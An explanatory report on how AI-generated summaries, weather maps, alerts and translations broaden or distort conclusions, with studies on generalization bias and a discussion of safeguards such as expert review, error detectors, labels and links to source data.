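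This example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten language models and looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- dropping a quantity, so that "many patients" becomes "patients"
- changing the past tense to the present, so that a result about the people studied seems to hold for everyone now
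- turning a description into a recommendation.

The table shows the percentage of 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, that contain at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. The "accuracy" prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt (%) | Accuracy prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
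| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse and, across the models tested, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the odds by 76 per cent compared with a temperature of 0.7, although users may not be able to do this in an ordinary chat window. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of full articles as in those that experts had written for a medical journal's digest.

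These figures count changes of scope, not all of which are errors. Some broad conclusions are well supported, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge which. The models date from early 2025 or before. The results still show that a prompt asking for accuracy can fail, so a developer should measure its effect before relying on it.

Dropped qualifications matter more when the reader is not an expert. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees to rate 18 research conclusions on five-point scales for how widely they applied and how credible they were. Each conclusion appeared in the present tense without qualification ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a phrase such as "the study suggests".

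Psychologists rated the unqualified versions 0.32 points lower than laypeople did for how widely the finding applied, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. Both groups also rated these conclusions about 0.2 points less credible than laypeople did. The differences are modest, but they mean that an expert who approves an unqualified sentence may not realise how broadly the public will understand it. Language models are unlikely to correct this, since ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated unqualified claims as even more widely applicable and credible than laypeople did. When asked how best to report a result, 6 per cent of the human participants chose the unqualified version, while ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52 per cent of its responses.

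Weather forecasts depend on similar qualifications. If the data give a 30 per cent chance of storms in the south and the report reads "storms in the south", it omits the probability and adds a certainty that the data do not support. A forecaster would probably suspect that a probability was missing, but someone using the report to decide whether to cancel a school trip would have no reason to suspect it.

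### Invented towns and a misleading hurricane graphic

In January 2026 the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for the Camas Prairie in Idaho. The map showed two towns that do not exist, "Orangeotild", with a 10 per cent chance of high winds, and "Whata Bod", outside the area of stronger gusts. In *'Whata Bod'*, a Washington Post report, Mellen quotes the agency's explanation that a local office had used AI to create the base map. The post appeared on a Saturday, and the agency deleted it on the Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it.

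The map was an image, so it is only an analogy for hallucination in text, but it illustrates which errors the public can find. Anyone who lives on the Camas Prairie knows the names of the towns there, but would have had no way to tell if the map had given a real town the wrong chance of high winds.

An error of that less visible kind occurred in October 2026. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic about Hurricane Isaias, which reached the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. The graphic showed where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. It was wrong, and the manager had already published it for a non-expert audience when a meteorologist noticed the problem. The meteorologist told Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of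 Alabama and who described the case to Bittle. The account is second-hand and does not show whether anyone acted on the graphic.

The Idaho case also includes a small example of a dropped qualification. Mellen reported experts' worry that such mistakes could erode trust in the agency. The OECD's *AI-Generated Weather Maps Invent Fake Idaho Towns, Raising Trust Concerns*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, describes an incident that "eroded trust". The OECD labels this text as AI-generated and not its official view. The entry may draw on other news reports, but someone who read only the entry would think it was established that the agency had lost trust.

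People who rely on translations also cannot check what they receive. American weather warnings have long appeared almost exclusively in English. *NOAA Bets on AI to Translate Weather Warnings* (Watts, 2026), a blog post, describes a study of how the National Weather Service is using AI to translate them. An imperfect translation can still be much better than none, because people who read no English may otherwise get no usable warning.

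Readers of a translated weather alert who don't know English can check only the numbers and place names against the original. The most dangerous errors may be in the ordinary words. In the United States, a tornado "watch" means that tornadoes are possible, while a "warning" means that one is imminent or has already been detected. A translation that confused the two would look correct to these readers. To measure how often this happens, an agency would need bilingual reviewers who know the official terms, because a translation can read fluently even when its meaning has changed.

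### Human writers make these mistakes too

The human-written reports that generated ones would replace are usually imperfect. According to Bittle, most emergency managers are not very good at writing alerts. They use jargon the public may not understand and leave things out. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research in which conventional discharge reports were often late or incomplete, or did not give a workable plan for care at home.

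Computer-generated wording can be better than a forecaster's. SumTime's developers built a system that avoided ambiguous phrases such as "by evening". When they asked people who used marine forecasts to compare its texts with human ones, the users tended to prefer the computer's, partly because of the choice of words. Human text is therefore not always the best standard for a lay audience. But the system was rule-based, so the result does not show that neural forecasts are equally clear, or that readers who preferred the wording understood the weather correctly.

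A fair test would give some people the forecaster's report and others the generated one, and ask both groups what weather they expect. Counting how often the generated report differs from the forecaster's would treat the forecaster's jargon and omissions as correct.

### Review, flags and links

Expert review is the most obvious safeguard, but it is slow. The doctors who checked summaries and links for Kambhamettu and colleagues needed 10 to 25 minutes for each summary of about 150 words. At ten minutes each, checking the Met Office's nearly 300 text products once would take about 50 hours. Weather texts are often shorter and their data easier to check, so the review could take less time, but no agency could check frequent forecasts for thousands of places this way.

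Reviewers also miss errors and disagree about them, as the doctors in Zaretsky and colleagues' study did. Knowing where to look may help them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, a study of 100 emergency cases, suggests that different types of error tend to appear in different parts of a summary.

An expert reviewer can accept a sentence that would mislead readers who lack the same knowledge. The meteorologist consulted by González-Corbelle and colleagues used his own knowledge to accept the unsupported mention of hail, but a farmer who read the same sentence might take it as a forecast and cover the crops. A reviewer should therefore ask what the public will conclude from a sentence, as well as whether a colleague could defend it.

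An agency could instead publish an automatic detector's warnings, but readers might assume that a report without a flag was safe, just as they might assume that no hurricane was coming if a report omitted it. Suppose that 10 per cent of reports omit something critical, and that the detector performs as well as the fact-by-fact pipeline did on clinical notes, flagging 24.6 per cent of faulty texts and 2.7 per cent of clean ones. Out of 1,000 reports, it would flag about 25 of the 100 faulty ones and 24 of the 900 clean ones. Of the 951 without a flag, 75 would still be faulty, so the lack of a flag would reduce the risk only from 10 to 7.9 per cent.

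Such a checker is more useful to the agency than to the public. A forecaster has to look at only the 49 flagged reports instead of all 1,000, and about half of those 49 will have a real fault. The forecaster can consult the data to see which ones, but the public cannot.

General labels are easy to add, and the National Weather Service already has a policy of labelling experimental products. John Sokich, who worked there for 45 years, told Mellen that the missing label on the Idaho map was probably an oversight. Readers who see a general label know to be careful but not which sentence to doubt, and the small effect of the warning in Nahar and colleagues' experiment suggests that they would still miss most subtle errors.

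Links to the data have the best experimental support, and they may suit weather better than medicine. MeteoGalicia has a single map icon for each of its 20 weather values, so people can check a forecast of showers against a picture without knowing technical terms. A website could highlight the relevant zones when someone points at a sentence, and an invented mention of hail would have no icon to highlight. The links could also reveal omissions, because a storm icon with no linked sentence would stand out. A program should make these links by fixed rules where possible. GPT-4 made the links in Kambhamettu and colleagues' system, and experts found only 129 of 159 completely correct.

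Links do not help people who hear the forecast on the radio or read it in a text message. For them, the agency could require every report to include a sentence on each of a few severe hazards, even if only "No storms are expected." This would lengthen the report slightly, and a false sentence would be as harmful as leaving the hazard out. But a program could check each sentence against the table before publication, without having to work out what was missing.
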